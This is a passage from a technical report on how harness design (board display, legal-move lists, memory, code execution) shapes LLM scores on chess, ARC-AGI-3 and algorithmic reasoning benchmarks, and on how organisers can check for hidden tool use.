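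A ban on code also doesn't stop the model from searching through possible moves in text, in effect doing minimax by hand. As in Four in a Row, models differ widely in how much they write. The average turn in Game Arena's chess ranged from 1,531 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 to 29,989 for Grok 4.7.

Even the longest of these turns allows only a small search. If writing out and judging one position takes 30 tokens, 30,000 tokens cover about 1,000 positions. Checking every move and every reply, with 35 choices each, would mean covering 1,225. A model playing in text therefore has to choose which lines to follow, and that choice is a large part of what text-only chess is meant to test. More text doesn't reliably produce better play. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 976 and Grok 4.7 is rated 844, while the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated 1648 with 16,255 tokens per turn. An organiser could cap tokens to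 make the amount of searching more equal, but the cap would also restrict models that write at length for other reasons. Game Arena's pilot kept each provider's own limit and reported the token counts.

### Checks and how far they reach

The organiser's side is the easiest to check. Google and ARC Prize publish their harness code, so anyone can see whether a request includes a tool. ARC Prize's harness shortens long outputs and reasoning to keep the data it sends to the scoring server within 16 kilobytes per action, and it keeps the complete responses only in local recordings. Anyone who later looks for signs of tool use needs those recordings, because the online scorecard may not include the relevant passage.

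Token counts and response times give indirect evidence of tool use on the provider's side. If a model that usually produces 100 tokens per second takes five minutes to return a 3,000-token reply, generating the text accounts for only about 30 seconds. The rest could be a tool running or a queue at a busy data centre. Timing would be most useful for detecting a chess engine, but an engine finds a strong move in a fraction of a second, and that delay would be lost in ordinary variation. Strong play with a low token count is common, so it is weak evidence of tool use. Gemini 4 Argon outplays Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at chess with a third of the tokens, and a newer model may need less text. The provider also supplies the token count, so the count isn't independent evidence.

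At least in chess, the moves themselves are better evidence of whether a model had hidden help. A model secretly connected to a full-strength engine would almost always play the engine's preferred moves and would practically never attempt an illegal one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran Stockfish over the games in their pilot and found the models about level in the opening, with the weaker ones losing ground steadily from the middlegame on. The weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as the game progressed. Their results are hard to reconcile with a hidden engine, or even with a hidden program that lists legal moves. The best Gemini model rarely attempts an illegal move, so it could still have had such a program. The method also requires an engine for comparison, and none exists for ARC-AGI-3's invented games.

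ARC Prize has one statistical check. It accepts a submitted ARC-AGI-3 result only if the scores on public and semi-private tasks are within 15 percentage points of each other. A larger difference can reveal a system tuned to one set of games, but the check does little to detect tool use, since a hidden interpreter would help on both sets.

The organiser then has to rely on the provider's promise that no code runs during the test, preferably in a contract. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the data, and signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. These agreements protect the tasks from leaking but don't rule out running code, so an organiser has to ask for a separate clause that covers both the tools the provider's system calls by default and those a customer can select. ARC Prize also limits its verified leaderboard to trusted providers and requires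 commercial APIs to bring in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work generally. If it finds that someone manipulated a result, it can remove the score, disclose the manipulation publicly and bar the party from future tests. These penalties may discourage cheating, but they depend on someone discovering it.

An organiser can be certain that a model used no tools only by running it on the organiser's own computers with the network disconnected. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters for download. The leading closed models are available only through their companies' services, so a no-tools score for one of them always depends partly on trusting the company.

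## Accounting for board displays, legal-move lists and memory

Models that play without tools can still receive very different amounts of help. The harness determines how the board is displayed, whether the model sees a list of legal moves, and how much of its earlier work it keeps between turns. Each of these can change a score by tens of percentage points, even though none of them finds a good move for the model.

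Benchmark organisers have to measure the effects of board displays, legal-move lists and memory before they credit any gain to code execution, because a code sandbox also provides all three. A model with Python can print the board in any notation, list the legal moves with a chess library and save notes to a file. If its score rises, the cause may be a search program it wrote or just the notes it saved.

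### Three actions in LLM Chess

*LLM Chess*, the December 2025 benchmark in which a model can ask for the legal moves, includes experiments that change these aids separately. The models it tested, including o3, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, are far behind today's best, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between settings are still useful.

For every move, the harness starts a new conversation with no record of the game so far and offers the model three actions. `get_current_board` returns the board drawn with Unicode chess symbols. `get_legal_moves` returns every legal move. `make_move` plays a move and ends the turn. The model has up to ten exchanges to make its move and three attempts at each exchange to give a valid reply. If it runs out of either, it loses the game.

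Each model first plays 30 games as Black against an opponent that picks its moves at random. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and a game that reaches 100 moves is a draw. The most promising models then play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best of them, o3 at low reasoning effort, had an estimated rating of 758. It scored 71.9% against a Dragon 1 setting rated about 750 and 3.0% against one rated about 1375.

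Games against a random opponent also show how much the legal-move list alone can add to a model's score. When Saplin, one of the benchmark's creators, had random players play each other, White won only 10.5% of the games. Most such games end in a draw, so a player that picks blindly from the list should score about 50%. A model that can't produce legal moves scores 0%, so the list could raise the score of a model with no chess skill by about 50 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Max came close to this case, scoring 48.3% with 29 draws, one loss and no wins. For a model like this, supplying the list more or less turned chess into picking an item from a list, a possibility Saplin raises.

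Models could request the list of legal moves because, without it, too many models of the time would have bunched together at the bottom of the table. Even with it, 35 models scored 0%, all because they failed to follow the procedure rather than being checkmated. Most of the failures were replies that the harness couldn't parse as one of the three actions. Some models asked for the list and then proposed a move that wasn't on it.

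Fixing the replies could raise a score substantially. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% against the random opponent and finished only 62.4% of its games normally. The researchers then combined its suggestions with those of GPT-4.1-mini and had a model from the GPT-4.1 family read them all and send the final reply. Every game finished normally, and the score rose to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1-mini won no games when it filled every role itself, so most of the gain probably came from moves that the stronger model had already found but failed to send in a usable reply.

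Time limits had a similar effect. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to answer within the harness's default limit of ten minutes, mostly at higher reasoning effort. Against the engine, each such failure counted as a loss, so some models ranked lower at a higher effort setting.

### Changing the display and the list

*LLM Chess* ran its experiments on two models at low reasoning effort, again with 30 games per setting against the random opponent.

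| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default: Unicode board and move list, both on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always shown | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Move list always shown | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Board and list always shown | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in plain letters (ASCII) | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no move list | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Default plus all earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |
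| Board and list always shown, plus all earlier moves | 66.7% | 95.0% |

Chance can shift a 30-game score by up to nine points either way, judging by how often o4-mini drew in a longer run. Differences of 20 points or more are probably real, but those under ten may be due to chance.

The largest gain for o4-mini came from putting the board and the legal-move list in the prompt. It could already get both by asking, so the change only spared it from managing a conversation of several steps. An organiser who saw only the 73.3% might have concluded that o4-mini often couldn't beat random moves at chess, when much of its trouble was with the procedure.

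The display strongly affected o4-mini's performance but barely affected Grok 3 Mini's. FEN also records castling rights and en passant, which the Unicode drawing leaves out, so the 22-point gain may come partly from this extra information. But a program that only converted the board to FEN could have produced the same gain, which would then have looked like a benefit of running code.

When *LLM Chess* tested models without a legal-move list, it also switched the board to FEN, because a model can't work out every legal move from the Unicode drawing. The right comparison is therefore the FEN row that keeps the list, as the paper's appendix explains. Compared with that row, removing the list lowered Grok 3 Mini's result by about 27 points and o4-mini's by about eight, though the smaller loss could be chance. The main text reports that o4-mini improved by about ten points without the list, but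 that figure comes from a comparison with the default setup and so reflects both changes.

A model with an interpreter and a library such as python-chess can get the list of legal moves without working it out itself. If Grok 3 Mini had started from FEN alone and then gained 27 points with such a library, there would be no reason to think the model had searched even one move ahead.

Models blundered less often when the prompt included the earlier moves, but their scores mostly did not reflect this. *LLM Chess* counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chances by at least 30 percentage points, according to Stockfish. With the earlier moves included, blunders fell from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's moves and from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok 3 Mini's. o4-mini's score rose by only three points, but the score is a poor measure of this change because a random opponent rarely punishes a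 blunder.

The effects also don't add up. Showing the board and list raised Grok 3 Mini's score by ten points and showing the move history raised it by 13, but showing all of them together raised it by only five. Organisers therefore have to test the combination they intend to use, rather than measure each aid separately and subtract the total from a later result. The experiments used only opponents that played at random, so they don't show how these aids affect results against stronger ones.

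### OpenAI's two settings

ARC-AGI-3's official harness supplies no tools, but it became the subject of a dispute about memory in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the benchmark, which surprised OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed much of the low score on how the harness handled the model's earlier work.

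A reasoning model generates private text before it replies. The official harness discarded this text after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, and a single game can produce several hundred. Partway through a game, the model would lose the record of the early experiments that taught it what each key did.

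OpenAI ran the games through its Responses API and changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns. The second, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model keeps the gist of the early turns. Both are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them.

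GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time on each action and followed more consistent strategies when its reasoning was retained. Compaction then raised the score further while reducing the amount of text. GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. Together, the two settings roughly tripled the score and cut output tokens to a sixth.

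Press reports and OpenAI's post put scores from different sets of games side by side. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies which set each of GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores came from, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* does the same for GPT-5.5.

| Score | Model | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
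| 0.4% | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Official |
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official |

"Tripled" refers to the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, both on the 25 public games. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is fivefold, but part of it comes from the change of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but those two scores come from different games and harnesses, so they don't show which model is better.

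OpenAI's comparison is good evidence that memory affects the score, because it used the same model and games in both conditions and the company describes no tool among the changes. OpenAI published only the combined result, so the comparison is weaker evidence about either setting alone. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score and ran its version of the test itself.

ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, but it is questionable whether this made them fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the same harness would have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

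François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He didn't object to general settings that a provider offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different providers might make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

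### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
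| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but barely in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, because ARC Prize publishes only one run for each condition and one of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, more than the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%.

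The better results also cost less at every level. If each cost covers the 55 semi-private games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and the 62.7% run about $475. People in ARC Prize's tests received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

ARC Prize also compared speed and token use across the public and semi-private games, using the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. If all 80 games ran at all six levels, the comparison covers only about a third of the 480 combinations. It leaves out every game that Astra failed to solve in the Standard harness, and the savings on those games could be larger or smaller.

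The harness does not account for all of Astra's improvement over earlier models. On the semi-private games in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that some coverage compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. Better memory didn't bring the older model anywhere near 100%, even on the public games. A model has to work out something useful about a game before memory can help it much.

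Later models show the same effect, but not to the same degree. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard results with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7% without naming the harness, presumably from a Provider Adapter run. If so, Claude Fable 5.2 gained about 16 points from the change of harness and Gemini 4 Argon almost 48, and GPT-6.2 Astra would overtake Claude Fable 5.2 for first place. Because the gains differ between models, no fixed correction could convert scores from one harness to the other.

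### What the gap measures

Astra's rise from 62.7% to 98.6% does not appear to come from running code. Under ARC Prize's rules, code execution is off in both harnesses unless declared, and the only difference ARC Prize describes between them is in memory. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes an interface in which a structured reply contains exactly one game action, and it mentions no tool for running code. ARC Prize reports Astra's runs with a code sandbox separately.

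The gap is therefore best explained by context retention. A hidden tool may have run on OpenAI's servers, but to explain the gap, it would have to be available only through the settings that the Provider Adapter harness uses. Otherwise, it could have run in either condition.

It is harder to say which part of context retention produced the gain. The gap was 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have had little or no private reasoning to retain. In that condition, the gain more likely came from compaction and a fuller record of the conversation than from retained reasoning, which OpenAI put first in July. A run with only retained reasoning or only compaction would settle the question, but ARC Prize hasn't published one.

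In the Standard column, Astra surprisingly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, where it can carry notes forward, while at low effort it works privately and then loses the result. Chance could account for some of the difference, but 18 points is equivalent to about ten whole games.

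Astra's play in the Provider Adapter harness also shows that a low action count is poor evidence of code execution. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that tries out its moves in a program before playing them would also have a low action count.

A model's notes can look like code. ARC Prize published some notes that Astra had chosen to carry forward, including `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, which lists changes to make, in order, to two coloured mechanisms. Astra invented this shorthand during the game. It read the line on a later turn and chose the actions itself, without an interpreter running the line. These notes are a form of memory, and the planning in them is the model's own.

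### Why ARC Prize publishes both scores

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with its own developer's memory features. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under the Standard conditions. It now reports both on its leaderboard and says it labels each one.

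Both positions have merit. A person playing ARC-AGI-3 remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after every action makes the comparison with people less equal. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the human test in this respect, and also closer to how customers use the models.

However, a provider's memory features are part of its product, so a difference between two Provider Adapter scores may come as much from better compaction as from a better model. ARC Prize also can't read the retained reasoning. In the Standard harness, everything a model carries from one turn to the next is visible, so a researcher can see when the model first identified a rule and whether it later lost it. That record may be more useful than a higher score for studying how a model learns a game.

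### Matching the aids before adding an interpreter

The simplest way to keep these effects out of a test of code execution is to give the text-only model the same aids the sandbox provides. If the sandbox contains a library that lists legal moves, the text-only prompt should include that list. If the program can print the board in FEN, the prompt should show the board that way too. Both versions should also allow the same number of retries and keep the same amount of earlier reasoning.

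Memory is the easiest of these to overlook, because a sandbox usually keeps its files between turns. Suppose an organiser adds a sandbox to ARC Prize's Standard harness and Astra's score at maximum effort rises from 62.7% to 98%. The saved files alone might explain this 35-point gain, since the Provider Adapter harness produced one of that size with no sandbox. The organiser can test this with a third version in which the model can read and write text files of the same total size but can't execute anything. Only an improvement over that version would be evidence that running code helped.

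Some systems combine memory with code execution, which makes their effects harder to separate. Faisal describes one by Alexis Fox and co-authors that won the paper track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. It gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did, and lets it search that history with code. An improvement could come from having the full record or from being able to search it. Testing a version with a plain keyword search and no interpreter would help tell the two apart.

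The text-only version also has to leave room for improvement. Astra already scores between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, so an interpreter could add at most about three points there. To measure what code execution adds for a model this strong, an organiser would need to use harder games or compare the number of actions, the time and the cost instead of the score.

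## Comparing reasoning in words, simulated code and executed code

Once a text-only model has the same board display, move list and memory as a model with a sandbox, an organiser can compare their scores to see what code adds. But code adds two things at once, because the model writes its method as a program and a computer then runs it. Writing the program might help by itself, since the model has to spell out every step. To separate the two effects, the organiser also has to test a model that writes a program and works through it in text without running it.

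Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran this test on algorithmic problems such as arithmetic, sorting and route planning. They didn't use games, but game benchmarks can use the same design.

### The three routes

Suppose a problem gives the distances between five cities and asks for the shortest round trip. In route 1, the prompt forbids code, so the model reasons in words. It might pick a few promising trips and add up their lengths. In route 2, the model writes a Python program, perhaps one that tries all 24 orders of visiting the other four cities, and then works out in text what the program would output. In route 3, the researchers run the same program in Python and take its output as the answer.

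Tong and colleagues describe each route as having two parts. A trace generator, *E*, turns the problem *x* into a trace *z*, which is a written method. An executor, *ρ*, uses the problem and the trace to produce the answer *y*. The trace can be an explanation or a program, and the executor can be the model or Python.

| Route | Trace | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning in words | Explanation | Model | 17.21% |
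| 2. Simulated code | Program | Model | 17.37% |
| 3. Executed code | The same program | Python | 48.84% |

Routes 1 and 2 share an executor, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of writing code. Routes 2 and 3 share a program, so the difference between their scores is the execution gap. Routes 1 and 3 differ in both executor and program, so a researcher who tested only those two would see a gain of 31.6 points and couldn't tell whether it came from writing the code or from running it. Route 2 scored 17.37%, so almost all of the gain came from running the code.

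The separation is imperfect because in route 2 the model writes the program and the answer in a single reply, so it can ignore the program and answer the problem directly.

### Results on 40 tasks

The 40 tasks come from two existing collections, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and a suite the researchers wrote. The tasks contain 1,113 problems in total. Six models attempted every problem with three random seeds, which gives 20,034 sets of three answers. The models were Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small or old by late 2026.

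Simulated code scored 0.15 points higher than reasoning in words (95% interval −0.30 to 0.61), and executed code scored 31.47 points higher than simulated code (95% interval 29.20 to 33.71). Tong and colleagues calculated these intervals with a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the 1,113 problems and measuring how much each difference varied from sample to sample. Each sample kept all the answers to a problem together, which matters because 18 attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of 18 problems.

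The execution gap appeared in every model, from 23.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36.9 for Codestral. Switching from words to simulated code had only a small effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.2 points lower, and Codestral scored 0.8 points higher.

The gap varied much more between kinds of problem. It was 53 points on the six NP-hard tasks, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities, and 2.5 points on four tasks that need only a single pass through the data. The NP-hard tasks make up about a third of the problems and account for more than half of the overall gap. They are also the most similar to looking ahead in a game, because a simple program for them tries many combinations and keeps the best.

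Every model scored zero on ten of the tasks, whether it reasoned in words, simulated code or had code executed. Some of these were sorting tasks, which is surprising because a model that can write Python can normally sort a list. The cause may be an unusual answer format or the grading. The ten tasks lower all three accuracies and slightly narrow the average gap.

### Counting the disagreements

Routes 2 and 3 use the same program for each problem, so their answers can be compared in pairs. Only execution gave the right answer in 33.08% of pairs, and only simulation did in 1.61%. The accuracies imply that both were right in 15.76% and both wrong in 49.55%.

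The McNemar test uses only the pairs in which one route succeeds and the other fails, known as discordant pairs. If the two routes were equally good, each would win about half of these, as in a series of coin tosses. When one route alone is right *b* times and the other alone *c* times, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the routes were equally good. The calculation excludes pairs on which the routes agree because those pairs favour neither route.

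The formula is an approximation, and organisers with few discordant pairs sometimes use an exact version based on coin-toss probabilities instead. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against this in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* because the exact version is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the ordinary formula or a variant called mid-*p*, which stayed within its 5% error rate in all 9,595 situations they checked.

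In Tong and colleagues' comparison of executed and simulated code, only execution was right about 6,600 times and only simulation about 320 times, so the test is hardly necessary. For reasoning in words against simulated code, the test gave *p* = 0.39, so if the two routes were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

The four outcomes also show where the execution gap comes from. Let *C* be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let *e* be the share of those cases in which the model simulates the program and gets a wrong answer, and let *r* be the share of the other cases in which the model gets the right answer anyway. Then

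execution gap = Pr(*C*) × *e* − Pr(not *C*) × *r*.

Here Pr(*C*) is 48.84%, and the published shares give an *e* of about 68% and an *r* of about 3%. So when the models worked through a correct program in text, they got the answer wrong about two times in three. They almost never reached the right answer when the program was wrong. The 3% may overstate their ability to repair a bad program, since it would also include cases where a model ignored its program and solved the problem directly.

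The formula also implies that running code can help only when the program is right. An interpreter prevents mistakes in carrying out a method but can't correct a bad one. In this study, just over half the programs failed. About 70% of those ran to the end and returned a wrong answer, and the rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

To see how difficulty affects each route, Tong and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic model:

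logit(*p*) = α + β(route) + γτ + δ(route) × τ + *u*(problem) + *u*(seed).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The β terms set each route's starting level. τ is the problem's difficulty, such as the number of digits in an arithmetic problem. In a game, it could be the number of moves that a player has to look ahead. γ describes how strongly difficulty lowers accuracy overall, and the δ terms let each route decline at its own rate. The two *u* terms allow for problems that are harder than their τ suggests and for lucky or unlucky seeds. Accuracy fell with difficulty when the model reasoned in words or simulated code, but stayed much higher when the code was executed.

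### Does writing code help at all?

The interval of −0.30 to 0.61 points suggests that any average benefit from writing code without running it is small. Tong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which treats every trace as a core that determines the answer plus surface variation, such as the choice of words or variable names. In a simple linear model, an explanation in words can't lead to better answers than a program if it has the same core and differs only in having more surface variation. The argument assumes this shared core, so it can't show that real explanations and programs have one.

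In a better test, the researchers had models translate their programs into ordinary prose, and gave the prose to a model along with the original problem. In one version, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 32.7% from the problem alone, 55.7% with reasoning originally written in words, and 50.0% with the translated program. The program therefore kept most of the useful content, though some was lost in programming or translation. In the main version, with three models, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prose.

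This result may not hold in a game such as chess. Models have learned much chess advice that they can apply when reasoning in words but that is hard to express as a formula. If a model plays better by judgement than by tracing its own search program, route 1 will beat route 2, and the execution gap will overstate how much an interpreter helps an ordinary player.

### Newer models

Tong and colleagues tested two stronger models on 350 of the problems. The gaps between the three routes look smaller, but the routes have different numbers of graded answers, apparently because the researchers left out replies they couldn't parse.

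| Model | Words | Simulated code | Executed code | Published gap | Gap if missing answers count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 | 145 of 350 | 175 of 324 | 12.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 | 116 of 158 | 107 of 138 | 4.1 points | −2.6 points |

Executing the code helps GPT-5.4 whether missing answers are counted as failures or excluded. For Claude Opus 4.6, more than half the answers are missing with both simulated and executed code, so whether execution helps or hurts depends on how they are counted. The published 73.4% for simulated code is also not comparable with the 52.7% for words, because the problems with usable answers may have been easier. Benchmark organisers should grade all routes on the same problems and count unusable replies as failures, or at least publish the scores calculated both ways.

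*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) provides better evidence about how well recent models simulate code. Models receive a finished program and an input, and must give the program's output without using any tools. The 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. Each case has two inputs, one of which makes the program run longer. In one example, the main loop repeats five times for one input and 1,002 times for the other.

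GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs for the shorter runs and 77.0% for the longer ones. At the provider's minimum reasoning setting, it correctly predicted 46.2% and 32.9%. At high effort, it was right 65.5% of the time when asked for the values of several variables partway through the longer run. The benchmark also contains 30 cases built on a single long routine from a graph library, on which the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly.

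On programs that finish in a few steps, a current model that reasons at length would probably show a much smaller execution gap than Tong and colleagues measured. On long runs, a gap of 20 points or more could easily remain. The longer inputs also involve different values and branches, so length may not be the only reason they are harder.

Training can shrink the gap further. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) recorded real program runs, turned them into step-by-step explanations in plain language, and trained models on the explanations, then rewarded the models for predicting outputs correctly. After this training, Code World Model correctly predicted the output of its own solutions to one set of contest problems 80.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the official version. The tests were the short examples that accompany contest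 problems, so the result is little evidence of how well the model can simulate a long search.

### Why long searches remain hard

Even a very reliable model will eventually make a mistake if a program has enough steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *H* steps without error with probability *s* when

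*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. A small improvement in accuracy therefore lets a model follow much longer programs, which helps explain why recent models simulate code so much better.

But game searches are long. At 35 moves per position, even a three-ply chess search without pruning covers 42,875 final positions. If each position took only one step, a model would need an error rate below about one in 62,000 steps to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

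To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then lists of words whose numbers the models had to add to a running total. The task needs no planning because the models are told what to look up and add. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. Part of the decline came from seeing its own earlier mistakes, which made new ones more likely. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

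The experiment was partly a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models on puzzles including Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. Models that reasoned at length did better than others at medium difficulty, but all of them failed once the puzzles became complex enough. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and argue that they failed at execution, not at reasoning. If so, a short program would have fixed the problem without improving the models' planning.

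Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, ruled out another possible explanation, that early errors spoil later steps. They had models uncover a hidden logical formula one term at a time and supplied the correct earlier terms at each step. The model only had to subtract the effect of those terms from some examples and work out the next one. Models without tools still did far worse as the number of earlier terms grew, because there was more to subtract. Even small models avoided this collapse when they could write and run code.

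### What else would change in a game

In Tong and colleagues' tasks, a correct program returns the correct answer, but a chess program can run without error and still choose a bad move because its formula for judging positions is crude. The advantage of executing code may therefore be smaller in games that a program can't search to the end than on algorithmic tasks. It may be larger in small games such as Four in a Row, where a deep search finds the best move.

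Route 3 also gives the model only one program per problem, which it can't revise after seeing the output. In tool-assisted play, a model can usually read an error message, fix the program and try again, which would probably raise the score with code well above what route 3 allows. However, only about 30% of the program failures in the study were syntax errors, crashes or timeouts, which are hard to miss. In the rest, the program ran but returned a wrong answer, and the model would have had to notice the mistake itself.

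To measure what revision adds, an organiser can run a fourth route in which the model sees its program's output and may change the program or override its answer. The score from this route does not measure the execution gap, because the final program may differ from the one the model simulated.

### Code compared with longer reasoning

A model without an interpreter can also improve by reasoning at greater length. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let four instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests but not to reason at length, alternate between writing text and running Python for up to ten turns. They compared each with a related reasoning model that had no interpreter, for example DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks ranged from correcting typing errors to competition mathematics.

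| Condition | Average over eight tasks | Countdown | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, words only | 46.6% | 39.7% | 35.0% |
| With code | 48.3% | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| With code and two worked examples | 66.5% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Reasoning model, words only | 61.9% | 81.6% | 71.8% |

In Countdown, the most game-like of the tasks, the model has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The models did worse at it when given only an interpreter. When they were also given two examples of successful solutions, which they had generated themselves from five practice problems, they did better than the reasoning models.

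Examples without code weren't enough either. DeepSeek V3 averaged 50.1% over the eight tasks with examples alone and 70.1% with both examples and code, so each made the other more useful. An organiser therefore also has to provide matching worked examples in the text-only version.

Allowing ten turns instead of two also raised DeepSeek V3's performance by 21% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 15%. This suggests that Tong and colleagues' single-attempt test understates what a model with an interpreter can do, though the extra turns let a model rethink its answer as well as its code.

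This study can't isolate the effect of code execution, because the paired models differ in training as well as tools. One pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking, spans two generations. The comparison is more useful for choosing a system. Code with examples beat the reasoning model in three of the four pairs and used fewer tokens in all four, but the reasoning models were far better at competition mathematics. Today's leading models reason at length and can also use code, so an organiser should test each one with and without an interpreter, at the same reasoning effort.

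### Grading the tools

*Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three levels of tool access on 15 code-breaking puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. At the first level, models could read the files and reason but not run code. At the second, they also had Python with its standard library. At the third, they also had internet access and could install any package or command-line program.

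Three models tried each puzzle three times at each level, for 405 runs in all.

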